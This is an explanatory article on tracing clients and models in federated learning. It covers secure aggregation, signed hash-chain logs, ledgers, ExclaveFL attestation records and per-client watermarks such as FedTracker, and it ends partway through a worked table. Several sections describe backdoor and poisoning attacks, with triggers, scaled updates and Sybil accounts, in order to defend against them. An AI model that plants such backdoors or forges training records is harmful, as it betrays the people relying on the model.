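# Tracing models and clients in federated learning: fingerprints, provenance records and accountability after an attack

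## How federated learning works and why it hides who did what

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server combines these changes into a global model and returns it to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without copying any of it to a data centre.

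Clients can be personal devices or whole organisations. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection agency, distinguishes cross-device systems, where a large number of phones or wearables each hold a little data, from cross-silo systems, where a few organisations such as hospitals or banks each hold a lot. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026), nine pharmaceutical companies work together on structural biology over a network that the company Apheris operates, and another network connects several hospitals with data on more than 50,000 patients. The difference matters for accountability because a consortium of nine knows its members by name, while a phone may take part in a few rounds and never come back.

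### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks some or all of the clients, often at random, and sends them the current global model. Each client trains that model on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model and begins the next round with the result. Training stops after a fixed number of rounds, or once the model performs well enough.

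Most systems average with a rule that McMahan and colleagues named federated averaging, or FedAvg, which gives more weight to clients with more data. Let w be the current global model, Δₖ the update from client k, nₖ the number of training examples that client k holds, and n the total number of examples across the K clients in the round. The next global model is then

w(next) = w + (n₁/n)·Δ₁ + (n₂/n)·Δ₂ + … + (n_K/n)·Δ_K

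McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as a weighted average of the clients' whole models, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one. If two hospitals send updates of equal size, the one with 9,000 scans moves the global model nine times as far as the one with 1,000.

A lot of information is lost before the averaging starts. To reduce communication, clients do much of the training locally. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes over them in batches of 50 takes 240 training steps, and the server receives only their net effect.

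### Why the result does not name its authors

In a simple example, a model has one parameter and three clients have equal amounts of data. The clients send updates of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, which average 0.5, so the parameter rises by 0.5. It would have risen by the same amount if the updates had been 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, or −1.0, 1.0 and 1.5, or if the clients that sent 0.2 and 1.0 had swapped updates. Someone who has only the global models from before and after the round can work out that the three updates add up to 1.5, but can learn nothing more about them.

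Larger models do not help, because a model with a million parameters yields a million such sums but also three million unknown values. Later rounds make tracing harder, since every client starts from the blended model and its update therefore depends partly on what the others did before.

Three clients is a realistic number. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, three US national security laboratories, built a prototype language model by averaging their model parameters at each stage of training. In a group this small, each member can learn something about the others by subtracting its own contribution from the total, which leaves the sum of the other two. With only two members, the subtraction would reveal the other member's exact contribution.

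A server can look up who sent the 1.0 if it keeps every update under its sender's name, but the original design gave it no reason to do so. McMahan and colleagues recommended that updates be short-lived, since they have no use once the server has applied them. They also pointed out that the server doesn't need to know where an update came from to average it, so clients could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. These suggestions protect privacy, but they also remove information that an investigator would later look for.

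### Secure aggregation

Hiding updates from the server protects users' privacy. In a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard, some parameters typically change only if the user has typed a particular word. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) noted in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that anyone who inspects such an update can tell which words the user has recently typed. They proposed secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. The server can then tell that at least one user typed a word, but not which users did.

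Clients hide their updates with random masks that cancel when the server adds the masked updates together. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the updates 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 4. A sends 0.2 + 5 + 2 = 7.2, B sends 0.3 − 5 + 4 = −0.7, and C sends 1.0 − 2 − 4 = −5.0. None of these numbers resembles the original update, but they add up to the same total as the original updates, 1.5. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, which makes each masked value look completely random to the server.

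When a phone drops out, some masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore split their secrets among one another beforehand, so that if enough of them remain, they can help the server remove the leftover masks. Each update also has a private mask, which protects a client whose message only arrives late. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues works even if up to a third of clients drop out. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without the protocol.

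Other systems achieve the same thing by encrypting updates so that the server can add them up without decrypting them. Help Net Security's *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (2026) reports on a doctoral thesis that tried this on about 21,800 heart recordings, divided among simulated hospitals. Encryption added roughly 30% to the computation when the hospitals held the same kinds of measurement on different patients, and about 1,200% when the data was divided in the most complicated way.

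All of this protects an honest client from a curious server, but it doesn't protect the server from a dishonest client, which can mask a harmful update as easily as a harmless one. Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that users follow the protocol. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) points out that hiding individual updates keeps clients from being accountable for what they contribute. The European Union briefing suggests looking for statistical outliers among the updates as a remedy for corrupted data, and also lists secure aggregation as a safeguard for confidentiality. These two measures conflict, because a server that uses secure aggregation can't see individual updates to check them for outliers.

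The server can still examine the combined model. In a method by Andreina and colleagues, randomly chosen clients test each new global model on their private data, compare its errors with those of earlier versions, and vote on whether to keep it. On two image datasets, this caught up to 100% of the backdoor attacks tested, provided that most clients in each round were honest. The server can use the vote to decide whether to discard the new model, but not to identify which of the round's participants spoiled it.

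### Poisoning, and honest clients who look guilty

Poisoning means corrupting a model by interfering with its training. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies poisoning attacks by their effect. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and operators usually notice because its accuracy falls. Targeted poisoning changes the answers to a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning changes the answer to any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, and leaves other answers unchanged. A client can carry out any of these attacks by mislabelling its training examples and then training as instructed. It can also use model poisoning, which means altering the update directly so that it contains numbers no honest training would have produced.

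One common attack combines both routes. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a malicious client that duplicates its training examples, adds the trigger to the duplicates, labels them with the attacker's chosen answer, and trains on the mixture. The client then multiplies its update by a scaling factor to counteract the averaging. With 100 equal clients, the server divides each update by 100, so a client that first multiplies its own by 100 gets its full change into the global model. One client in one round can therefore be enough to plant a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal the backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger. However, NIST notes that most backdoors fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly.

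It is hard to say how often attackers poison federated models outside research. The real poisoning cases that NIST documents involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from material that the public sent in. None of these was a federated system. Tests of tracing methods rely on attacks that researchers stage.

Even with the individual updates in hand, an investigator may not be able to identify the attacker by looking for an outlier, such as the client that sent 1.0 in the three-client example, because honest clients are often outliers too. Statisticians call data IID, for "independent and identically distributed", when every client's data looks like a random draw from the same pool. Federated data is usually non-IID, since one person's phone does not represent all users and a children's hospital does not see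 the same patients as a general one. The children's hospital may send unusual updates in every round simply because its patients are different. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) concluded that this variety makes anomaly detection ineffective even where the server can see the updates.

Backdoor attacks can also make honest clients look malicious. Suppose an attacker trains the model to answer "cat" whenever a trigger appears. Honest clients with many real photographs of cats also push the model towards "cat". Jia and colleagues point out that a score for how strongly each client pushed the model towards that answer will therefore be similar for these clients and the attackers. In their experiments, defences that try to filter out bad updates during training did poorly when the clients' data differed greatly or when many clients were malicious.

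### Four questions for an investigator

"Who did it?" can mean several things after an incident, and the evidence differs for each.

When a server has rejected a message, an investigator may need to find out who sent it. The investigator holds the message, or a signed record of the rejection, and needs a dependable link from it to a registered client. An ordinary digital signature provides that link but also creates a permanent record of who took part and when, which may itself be sensitive in a medical consortium. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) offers a compromise built on anonymous credentials, which let a client prove that it is a member without showing which member. Each submission carries a pseudonym that stays the same within a round, so that nobody can submit twice unnoticed, and changes between rounds. Two servers jointly check that the hidden update does not exceed an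 announced size.

If a submission fails, one committee opens just enough of it to tell whether the same unknown client has failed before. A separate committee can take the step that leads to the client's identity only after a set number of linked failures. Mishra and colleagues chose this delay because a client can send an oversized update by accident. The added cryptography takes a client about two milliseconds per submission. The scheme depends on two servers not colluding, and it does not protect against harmful updates within the size limit or one party registering as several clients.

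An investigator may have a model file, perhaps one that a regulator or customer has questioned, and whatever logs exist, and need to find out which training history produced that version. The parameters aren't enough to determine this, because different client updates can have the same average. An average of 0.5, for instance, could come from 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 or from many other sets of numbers. The investigator therefore needs records made during training that cover both the clients' work and the server's averaging, and that nobody could have altered since. *ExclaveFL* (2024), for example, relies on hardware that signs a statement about every such step.

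Every client receives the full model and can sell it. When an investigator has a suspect model found outside the group, *FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) separates ownership verification, which means proving that the model belongs to the group, from tracing, which means finding the member who passed it on. Tracing can't work under plain FedAvg, because every client receives an identical copy. The server has to give each client's copy its own watermark before sending it out. A watermark is a signal deliberately added to a model to show whose it is.

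The choice of watermark depends on the investigator's access to the suspect model. White-box verification means examining the model's parameters. Black-box verification means sending it inputs and checking its answers, which is often all an outsider can do with a model behind an online service. A watermark in the parameters can hold a string of bits, and ten bits are enough to number 1,024 clients, but reading it requires white-box access. The alternative is a deliberate, harmless backdoor that makes the model give pre-arranged answers to secret triggers. Black-box access is enough to check for it, although Shao and colleagues note that such marks usually show only whether the watermark is present, not whose copy it is. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by assigning each client a different list of answers to the same triggers.

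The word "fingerprint" has two meanings. In the older literature on tracing leaked copies, it means a mark that differs for each recipient. In work on the ownership of neural networks, as Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues observe, it typically means a trait that a trained model has without anyone embedding it. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for both, calling them invasive and intrinsic fingerprints respectively. An intrinsic fingerprint can help show that a suspect model descends from the group's model, but it cannot distinguish between clients who all received the same copy. "Client fingerprint" is a clearer term for a watermark that differs from one client's copy to the next.

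To find which client caused a wrong output, an investigator begins with the input and the model's answer. In the setting that Jia and colleagues study, the server has also stored global models and individual updates from selected rounds, and the task is to estimate how far each client's updates pushed the model towards that answer. *ProToken* (2026) addresses a similar task for text that a language model generates. Since every client has had some influence on the parameters, any method needs a threshold for how much influence counts as causing the output. Where secure aggregation has hidden the individual updates, the server cannot store them, and the investigator has only sums over groups of clients. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) starts from these sums.

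A correct answer to any of these questions identifies a client, but that client may not be the culprit. An intruder can take over an honest hospital's computer and send poisoned updates from it, or steal the hospital's copy of the model.

### Detection rates and false accusations

Two numbers describe how well a tracing method works. The detection rate is the share of guilty clients it names. The false accusation rate is the probability that it names a given innocent client. Neither means much alone, since accusing every client gives a perfect detection rate and accusing none gives a false accusation rate of zero.

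If one of 100 clients is guilty, a method that always catches the guilty client but has a 1% false accusation rate will also name about one innocent client on average (1% of 99). Only about half of its accusations will then be right. The 1% rate applies to each innocent client, and the investigation tests 99 of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of accusing at least one innocent client is about 63%. With 10,000 phones and one attacker, the same rate would produce about 100 false accusations.

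Poor methods can wrongly flag far more than 1% of honest clients. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify which clients had trained on text containing a hidden watermark. Applying the usual test to each client's update flagged more than 57% of the honest clients, even though the individual updates were visible. This happened because the global model had already learned the watermark from the guilty clients in earlier rounds, and the honest clients started their training from that model.

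An investigator needs a false-accusation rate of about 0.01% per client to keep the chance of any false accusation in a group of 100 below 1%, and a lower rate if the method runs after every round. Published error rates do not always refer to clients. Andreina and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 5%, but it counts clean versions of the global model that the vote wrongly rejected. A rate as low as 0.01% is also hard to demonstrate experimentally. A method that makes no false accusations in 100 independent tests on innocent clients may still have a true rate of nearly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 such tests without an error.

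## Recording every training step: hash chains, ledgers and ExclaveFL

The simplest records that can show an investigator how a model version came about combine two standard tools, digital signatures and hashes.

### Signed updates and chained hashes

When a hospital joins the group, it generates a public key and a private key. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the server, which files it under the hospital's name. The hospital then signs every update with its private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one requires the private key.

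A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Finding two files with the same code should be practically impossible. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) code, which is enough to identify a model of several gigabytes.

Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *RollupFL*, use these tools in an audit layer that works with FedAvg or any other rule for combining updates. For each update, the server records the client, the round, the time, the hash of the update and, in the stronger of two versions, the client's signature. At the end of round t, the server calculates a round hash:

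H(t) = hash of [ H(t−1), the hash of the round's records, the hash of the new global model ]

Each round hash includes the previous one, so the latest depends on every record since training began.

Suppose the three clients from the earlier example train for two rounds, starting from a parameter of 0. The four-character codes below are invented, and real ones would have 64 characters.

| Round | Signed updates | New global model | Hash of the records | Round hash |
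|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 0.2, B: 0.3, C: 1.0 | 0.5 | 3fa9 | 8e47 |
| 2 | A: 0.1, B: 0.2, C: 0.3 | 0.7 | d06c | 5b13 |

After the second round, C persuades the server's operator to swap two entries in the log, so that A appears to have sent the update of 1.0. The swap leaves the average unchanged, but checking the signatures exposes it, because A never signed that update and the operator cannot forge A's signature without A's private key.

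If the log had no signatures, the operator could swap the entries and recalculate the first round hash, changing it from 8e47 to, say, 20c5. The second round hash, 5b13, would then be wrong, since the server calculated it from 8e47. But the operator could recalculate that too, making the false log consistent. Only someone who had kept a copy of 8e47 or 5b13 could detect the change. A hash chain therefore needs witnesses who keep copies of the round hashes. The server can easily provide for this by sending each round hash to all clients along with the new global model.

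A signature should also cover the round number and the hash of the model that the client started from. Otherwise, someone could present A's genuine update from the first round as its update for the second.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular account's private key, but not who used it. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that nobody has stolen a key, and they acknowledge that a thief could submit updates in a client's name. A guilty client can therefore claim that its key was stolen.

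An account may also represent thousands of people. *Substra* (Galtier and Marini, 2019) describes open-source software for federated learning in which only institutions have credentials on the network. A signature in such a system identifies only the hospital, so the investigator needs the hospital's own access logs to find the employee.

One party can also enrol many times, which is called a Sybil attack. Each account has a proper key and produces valid signatures. An attacker with one account among 100 clients has to multiply its update by 100 to cancel out the averaging. With ten accounts, it can multiply each update by only ten, which is less conspicuous. The ten accounts can also vote together in a scheme like that of Andreina and colleagues, where clients decide whether to keep a new model. If an investigator identifies one account and the server excludes it, the other nine can still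 take part in training.

Cryptography alone can't prevent this, because a key pair doesn't reveal what other keys its owner has. Protection has to come from enrolment. A consortium of hospitals can check each applicant and sign a contract with it. An app with millions of users can at best tie each account to something that costs money, such as a phone number or a device.

Evidence that has to last for years also depends on its cryptography remaining secure. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that no attacker can break SHA-256 or the signature scheme ECDSA. If someone later learned to forge ECDSA signatures, a signature alone would no longer prove which account sent an update.

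### Checking a client by repeating its training

A signed update may still come from the wrong program or the wrong data. *Enhancing Data Provenance and Model Transparency in Federated Learning Systems* (Gu, Naraparaju and Zhao, 2024) extends the hash chain into the client's own training so that an auditor can check for this. After each pass over its data, the client hashes its current parameters together with the previous hash. It stores the result in a database with its client number, the round and the pass. The auditor can later repeat the training from the same starting point and compare the hashes, which should match exactly.

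Gu and colleagues measured how much recording slows training by simulating a federation on one machine, with two image-recognition models and three datasets. On two of the datasets, storing a full copy of the parameters after every pass roughly doubled the training time of the smaller model, which has 11 million parameters. Storing only hashes added about 3%. On the third, where training took little time, hashes added 44%. Running the hashing and storage in parallel with other work reduced these increases to about 2% and 37%.

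If a system keeps only hashes, an investigator can later confirm that a file is the original but cannot recover a file that everyone has deleted. This limits the investigation because methods that trace poisoning through past updates need the updates themselves.

The audit also requires someone to repeat the training on the client's private data. Even if the client cooperates, the result may differ slightly from the original, and any difference produces a completely different hash. For instance, processors that work in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. *ExclaveFL* cites the difficulty of repeating training exactly as a reason why even published code and data don't prove how a model was trained. A matching hash is strong evidence that the client trained as it claimed, but a mismatch shows cheating only if the auditor has reproduced the client's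 software, hardware and random choices.

### Ledgers

A group can keep the log in a distributed ledger instead of relying on one party to keep it. Every member holds a copy, and no single member controls the procedure for adding entries. Blockchains are the best-known kind of distributed ledger.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared a blockchain ledger with an ordinary log kept by a trusted server. They divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits unevenly among 50 simulated clients, 20 of which took part in each of 20 rounds. Up to 30% of the clients were malicious. Some reversed the sign of their updates to undo the others' progress, and some tried to plant a backdoor. Neither type of record affected the model's accuracy. With FedAvg, a round took 44 milliseconds without records, 50 with the ordinary log and 137 with the blockchain.

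With 30% malicious clients, the auditor identified 95% of them using the blockchain and 65% using the ordinary log. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the improvement to signatures and unalterable records, but it is unclear why these would help. A malicious client can put a valid signature on a harmful update. The signature helps to prove who sent the update, but the auditor still has to recognise it as harmful, and both types of record contain the same updates. They also give no false accusation rate. Their results are better evidence of a ledger's overhead than of how well it finds attackers.

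MELLODDY was a much larger deployment, a three-year project in which ten competing pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. According to Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019), the planned ledger would work like a bank statement, and partners could request a log of all activities after a training run. Owkin developed the platform, which builds on Substra. Owkin's *Federated learning in healthcare* (2021) describes MELLODDY as a ledger-based collaboration and states that such ledgers log access, permissions and every operational step.

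According to Galtier and Marini, Substra's ledger records the hashes of each training task's input and output models, a reference to the training program, and a list of the data used and where it is stored. It also records the permissions, the task's status and the institution that ordered it. The data and models themselves stay outside the ledger. Since one task's output model is another's input, an investigator can follow the entries back from a finished model to the datasets it was trained on.

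Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) report in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that the MELLODDY platform completed 219 training plans in the third year, each typically with about 20 passes over the data. They explain that the component that hands out tasks can keep its records centrally or on a ledger, but they don't specify which option the yearly runs used. The evidence that MELLODDY used a ledger in practice therefore comes mainly from Owkin.

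The records would have been of limited use against a saboteur in any case, because the companies masked their updates with secure aggregation. An investigator could have linked a company to a masked update but not examined what it contained. Without masking, an attacker who had a single company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a particular compound was in that company's training data. Oldenhof and colleagues did not plan for sabotage because they reasoned that a company that wants a good model has no incentive to spoil it. They considered only partners who follow the rules while trying to learn each other's secrets.

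Substra has since dropped the ledger. Its *hlf-k8s* component, which ran the ledger, has been archived and unmaintained since February 2024, and version 0.35.0 removed the ledger option from the documentation, according to Substra's *Releases*.

Even a ledger that nobody can alter can contain false entries, because the members supply them. A company could register the approved program, run a different one, and enter the hash of the result. The entry would look the same as an honest one. Galtier and Marini acknowledge a similar problem with model theft, since no software is completely safe on a machine that someone else controls. They suggest that special hardware might eventually help.

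### Why an attestation at start-up is not enough

The proposed hardware is a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which a processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. When the program starts, the hardware hashes its code and signs the result. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets a remote party check which program the machine has loaded.

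Several federated learning systems already use such attestations. *ExclaveFL*, which researchers from Imperial College London, Microsoft and the Indian Institute of Science presented at the cloud-computing conference SoCC in November 2026, identifies two weaknesses in them.

An attestation made at start-up describes only the system's state at that time. Suppose a hospital loads the approved training program and receives a valid attestation. The attestation covers the program but typically not the training data, which may not be available yet. The hospital can then train on half of its scans to save money, or use different scans in each round, and the attestation remains valid. It also contains nothing about the final model, so an auditor would have to repeat the training to connect the attestation to that model.

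These systems also rely on keeping secrets inside the protected area. To show that an update comes from the approved program, they send it over an encrypted connection whose key exists only there. However, researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such areas through side channels, which are indirect clues such as how a program uses shared memory. A dishonest hospital fully controls its own machine and has plenty of time to try this. Once it has the key, it can send any update, and the server will accept it as coming from the approved program.

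### Exclaves and their records

ExclaveFL runs training tasks in exclaves, protected areas that guarantee integrity but not secrecy. The machine's owner may be able to read everything in an exclave but cannot change the program or its data from outside. The only secret is the key that signs attestations, which a separate security processor keeps out of reach of all software. A side-channel attack on the exclave's memory therefore reveals nothing that would help forge a signature. The design assumes that nobody physically extracts the key from the security processor, which would take considerable money and expertise.

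After each training step, the program in an exclave also has the security processor sign a record containing the program's hash and the hashes of all inputs and outputs. The signed record proves that this program turned these inputs into these outputs at least once.

One round with three hospitals might produce the following records, with letters standing for hashes. Only the first hospital's own steps are shown:

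- Training program: global model g1 and dataset d1 → local model m1
- Noise program: local model m1 → protected model n1
- Averaging program: protected models n1, n2 and n3 → average a1
- Model-update program: global model g1 and average a1 → global model g2

The noise program adds random numbers that limit how much the model reveals about any one patient. In the next round, every hospital's training record should list g2 as an input. If the server secretly sent one hospital a different model, that hospital's record would show it.

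A dataset may be too large to load at once, so the hospital packages it as a disk image divided into blocks. Software hashes every block, then hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the exclave check each block as it reads it. The final hash is combined with a random number and added to the training record. The random number prevents an outsider who has guessed the dataset's contents from confirming the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the record.

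Anyone can run the storage service that holds the records, because changing a record invalidates its signature and withholding one leaves a visible gap.

### What an auditor checks

The auditor, who may be a participant, a customer or a regulator enforcing a law such as the EU AI Act, first discards all records with invalid signatures. The auditor then links two records whenever an output hash of one matches an input hash of the other. If v and u are records, there is a link from v back to u when

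inputs(v) ∩ outputs(u) ≠ ∅

which means that at least one of v's inputs came from u. The links form a graph that leads from the finished model back to every dataset. If someone replaces n1 with another file on its way to the server, the averaging record will list an input that no other record has as an output, and the link will be missing.

*ExclaveFL* works through five claims that an auditor can test with such a graph:

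| Claim | What the auditor looks up | Sign that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ran the agreed programs | The program hash in every record | A hash that is not on the approved list |
| Nobody altered files between steps | For each input, a record with the same hash as an output | A missing link |
| Clients added noise and the server included every client | Whether the graph has the shape that the training plan requires | A missing record, or a link that skips a step or a round |
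| Each client kept the same dataset | The client's dataset hash in every round | A hash that changes |
| Clients filtered their data first | Whether the dataset hash also appears as an output of the approved filter | No matching filter record |

The auditor needs only hashes for these checks, not the patients' data.

A failed check doesn't always identify a culprit. If n1 changed between the hospital and the server, the hospital, the server or someone who intercepted the file could be responsible. A missing record might mean that a client is hiding something or that its machine crashed. The researchers promise only that deviations will be detectable, and they concede that an attacker can prevent an audit from succeeding, for example by blocking the service.

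The records also identify programs and files rather than clients. An investigator needs separate evidence to connect a signing key with a hospital, particularly if the hospital rents its machine from a cloud company. Client signatures can provide part of this evidence. If the hospital signs n1 when it sends the file and the server signs a receipt, the signatures can later show on whose side the file changed.

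### The prototype and its cost

The researchers built a prototype on NVFlare, Nvidia's open-source framework for federated learning. NVFlare still organises the training but runs outside the exclaves, so an auditor doesn't have to trust it. The exclaves are virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, a security technology in AMD's server processors.

True exclaves would require small changes to AMD's proprietary firmware, which the researchers couldn't make. They instead signed the records with a virtual TPM, a software stand-in for the security processor. The virtual TPM runs at a higher privilege level than the exclave but on the same main processor, and it shares components such as memory caches with programs that an attacker may control. A side-channel attack on the signing key is therefore still conceivable, though harder than in an ordinary protected area, so the prototype's guarantees are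 weaker than the design's.

The tests ran FedAvg for ten rounds with one server and four clients on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They covered six models, each with at most 124 million parameters. The table shows how much slower training was than with unprotected NVFlare. It also shows the slowdown from running NVFlare in protected virtual machines without recording each step.

| Model | Training data | Processors | Slowdown with step records | Slowdown with protected machines only |
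|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Wikipedia text | GPU | just under 10% | about 4% |
| DistilGPT2 | Wikipedia text | GPU | 6% | 1% |
| BERT | Medical abstracts | CPU | 8% | 4% |
| MobileBERT | Medical abstracts | CPU | 5% | 4% |
| VGG9 | Small photographs | CPU | 9% | 4% |
| LeNet | Small photographs | CPU | 11% | 7% |

For GPT-2, the total time rose from 2 hours 59 minutes to 3 hours 18 minutes. More than half of the increase came from coordinating the steps and moving the model between them, because each step runs in its own virtual machine. Hashing a gigabyte of data took 687 milliseconds, and signing the result took only 4 milliseconds. AMD's real security processor supplied a signed report in less than 7 milliseconds, so a version with true exclaves should run at a similar speed.

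Auditing also takes little time and storage. An ordinary virtual machine took 19 seconds to check all signatures and build the graph from artificial records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds. The records took up 162 megabytes.

The experiments measured speed and storage rather than how many cheating clients an auditor would catch, so the case for detection is based on the system's design. The system also needs server processors with special security features, which makes it better suited to hospitals and banks than to phones.

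### False data in an approved program

A client can still poison the model without breaking any of the rules that the auditor checks. Suppose a hospital adds scans with a trigger and the false label "healthy" to its dataset before training begins. The exclave hashes these scans like any other data, and the hash stays the same in every round. The approved program trains on the dataset, and the server includes the result in the average. All five claims in the table hold, even though the finished model has a backdoor.

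The researchers explicitly exclude poisoning that happens before training. They propose running existing defences as recorded steps, so that an auditor can confirm that each client applied them. This approach protects only as well as the defences do. The prototype's filter removes toxic and abusive text, but would let through a medical abstract with the wrong disease marked in it. A program that rejects unusual updates could also reject those from honest clients with unusual data.

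The records still limit what an attacker can do. The hospital can't multiply its update by 100, because the approved program doesn't do that and the auditor would notice a different program. Its backdoor therefore has to survive being averaged with the other clients' updates without amplification. The hospital also can't adjust its false data between rounds in response to how the model develops.

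The dataset hash also helps after the attack, if the consortium's contract lets an inspector examine a suspected hospital's data. The hospital can't substitute a clean dataset, because its hash wouldn't match. A doctor could then find the trigger by looking at the scans. Ordinary wrong labels would be harder to interpret, because honest hospitals make mistakes too. A deleted dataset can't be recovered from its hash, so the contract would also need to require members to keep their data.

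## A different mark in each client's copy: FedTracker and TraMark

Training records can show how a group made its model, but not who passed it on, because copying a file leaves no entry in those records. To trace a leak, the server has to put a different mark in each client's otherwise identical copy.

*Who Leaked the Model?* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes one such leak, in which a language model that Meta had released only to selected users became public in 2023. Federated learning gives a leaker more opportunities, because each client receives a new copy in every round.

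### One mark for the whole group

The first watermarks for federated models were designed only to prove that a model belonged to the group. In *WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020), the server creates 100 images of random noise, each with a coloured pattern and an arbitrary label. After every averaging step, the server retrains the global model on these images until the model gives those labels.

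To check a suspect model, the server sends it the same 100 images. An unrelated model with ten possible answers would get about ten right by chance. Tekgul and colleagues require at least 47, which such a model would reach less than once in 18 billion billion attempts.

The server repeats the retraining in every round because ordinary training wears the mark away. When the server embedded the mark only once, before training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the final model gave the chosen label for 15% of the watermark images. Repeated retraining kept the figure at about 99% and reduced the model's accuracy by 0.17%. Embedding the mark only at the end would let a client steal the almost finished, unmarked model from the round before. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) describes WAFFLE's noise patterns as the baseline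 for many later schemes.

*FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021) moved the marking to the clients. Each client trains its own secret mark into the shared model and can later prove, without revealing the mark, that it helped create the model. Missing marks also expose free riders, clients that join only to obtain the model and contribute no real training.

The shared model has to hold all these marks, and they can conflict. One client's mark may require a certain combination of parameters to be positive while another's requires it to be negative. Li and colleagues proved that parameters satisfying every mark exist as long as the total number of bits in the marks is no greater than the number of parameters available to hold them.

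Neither method can identify a leaker, because every copy contains the same marks. Yu and colleagues observe that a client that sold the model would not present its own mark. Shao and colleagues add that the server can hardly check what clients embed, so a client could plant a harmful backdoor while claiming to add a watermark.

### FedTracker's bit strings

In FedTracker, the server does all the marking and adds two marks. After averaging, it retrains the global model on noise patterns like WAFFLE's, which gives every copy the same black-box proof of ownership. It then makes one copy per client and writes a different string of bits, 128 by default, into each. Reading this client fingerprint requires the model file.

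The server embeds the bits in batch-normalisation layers, which many image-recognition networks contain. These layers rescale the previous layer's outputs to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then multiply each output by a learned weight and add a learned offset. The server uses these weights in the deeper layers, where averaging is less likely to erase a mark.

Let W be the list of these weights, and let F be a client's string, written with +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The server also gives each client a secret key A, a table of random numbers with one row for each bit. It adjusts W until

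sgn(A·W) = F

Each row of A combines all the weights into one number, and the sign of that number is one bit. Every bit therefore depends on all the weights, and someone without the key can't tell which combination to disturb.

The server makes the adjustment by gradient descent, that is, by repeatedly changing the weights a little in the direction that reduces an error measure. Here the measure is a hinge loss. If b is the list of numbers A·W, and N is the number of bits, the loss is

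L = max(δ − b₁f₁, 0) + max(δ − b₂f₂, 0) + … + max(δ − b_N f_N, 0)

The product b₁f₁ is positive when the first bit has the right sign. Each bit adds to the loss until it is right by a margin of at least δ, so that small later changes to the weights won't flip it. The server stops once the string is strong enough, to avoid changing the model more than necessary.

The clients' strings should differ as much as possible, so the server searches for a set in which even the two most similar strings differ in many bits. The total number of bits across all the strings should also exceed the number of weights. Otherwise, by the result of Li and colleagues, one set of weights could satisfy every client's string at once, and a leaked copy might match several clients. FedIPR has the opposite requirement, because it has to fit all the marks in one model.

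### A four-bit example

Suppose a model has four batch-normalisation weights, w₁ to w₄, and hospital A's string is + − + −. To keep the arithmetic simple, all hospitals in this example share one key, which produces the numbers

b₁ = 5(w₁ − w₂), b₂ = 5(w₂ − w₃), b₃ = 5(w₃ − w₄), b₄ = 5(w₄ − w₁)

After averaging, the weights are 1.00, 0.98, 1.04 and 1.02. The key turns them into 0.1, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, whose signs are + − + +. The last bit is wrong for hospital A, and the other three are right by less than the margin δ of 0.5, so the loss is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.6.

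The server changes the weights in hospital A's copy to 1.06, 0.96, 1.08 and 0.96. Applying the key to them now gives 0.5, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.5. All four signs are right by at least the margin, so the loss is zero. No weight has moved by more than 0.06.

Hospital A sells its copy, and the buyer trains it further. When the group obtains the file, the weights are 1.14, 1.06, 1.04 and 0.96. The group compares them with the strings of hospitals A and B:

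| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Wrong bits | Similarity score |
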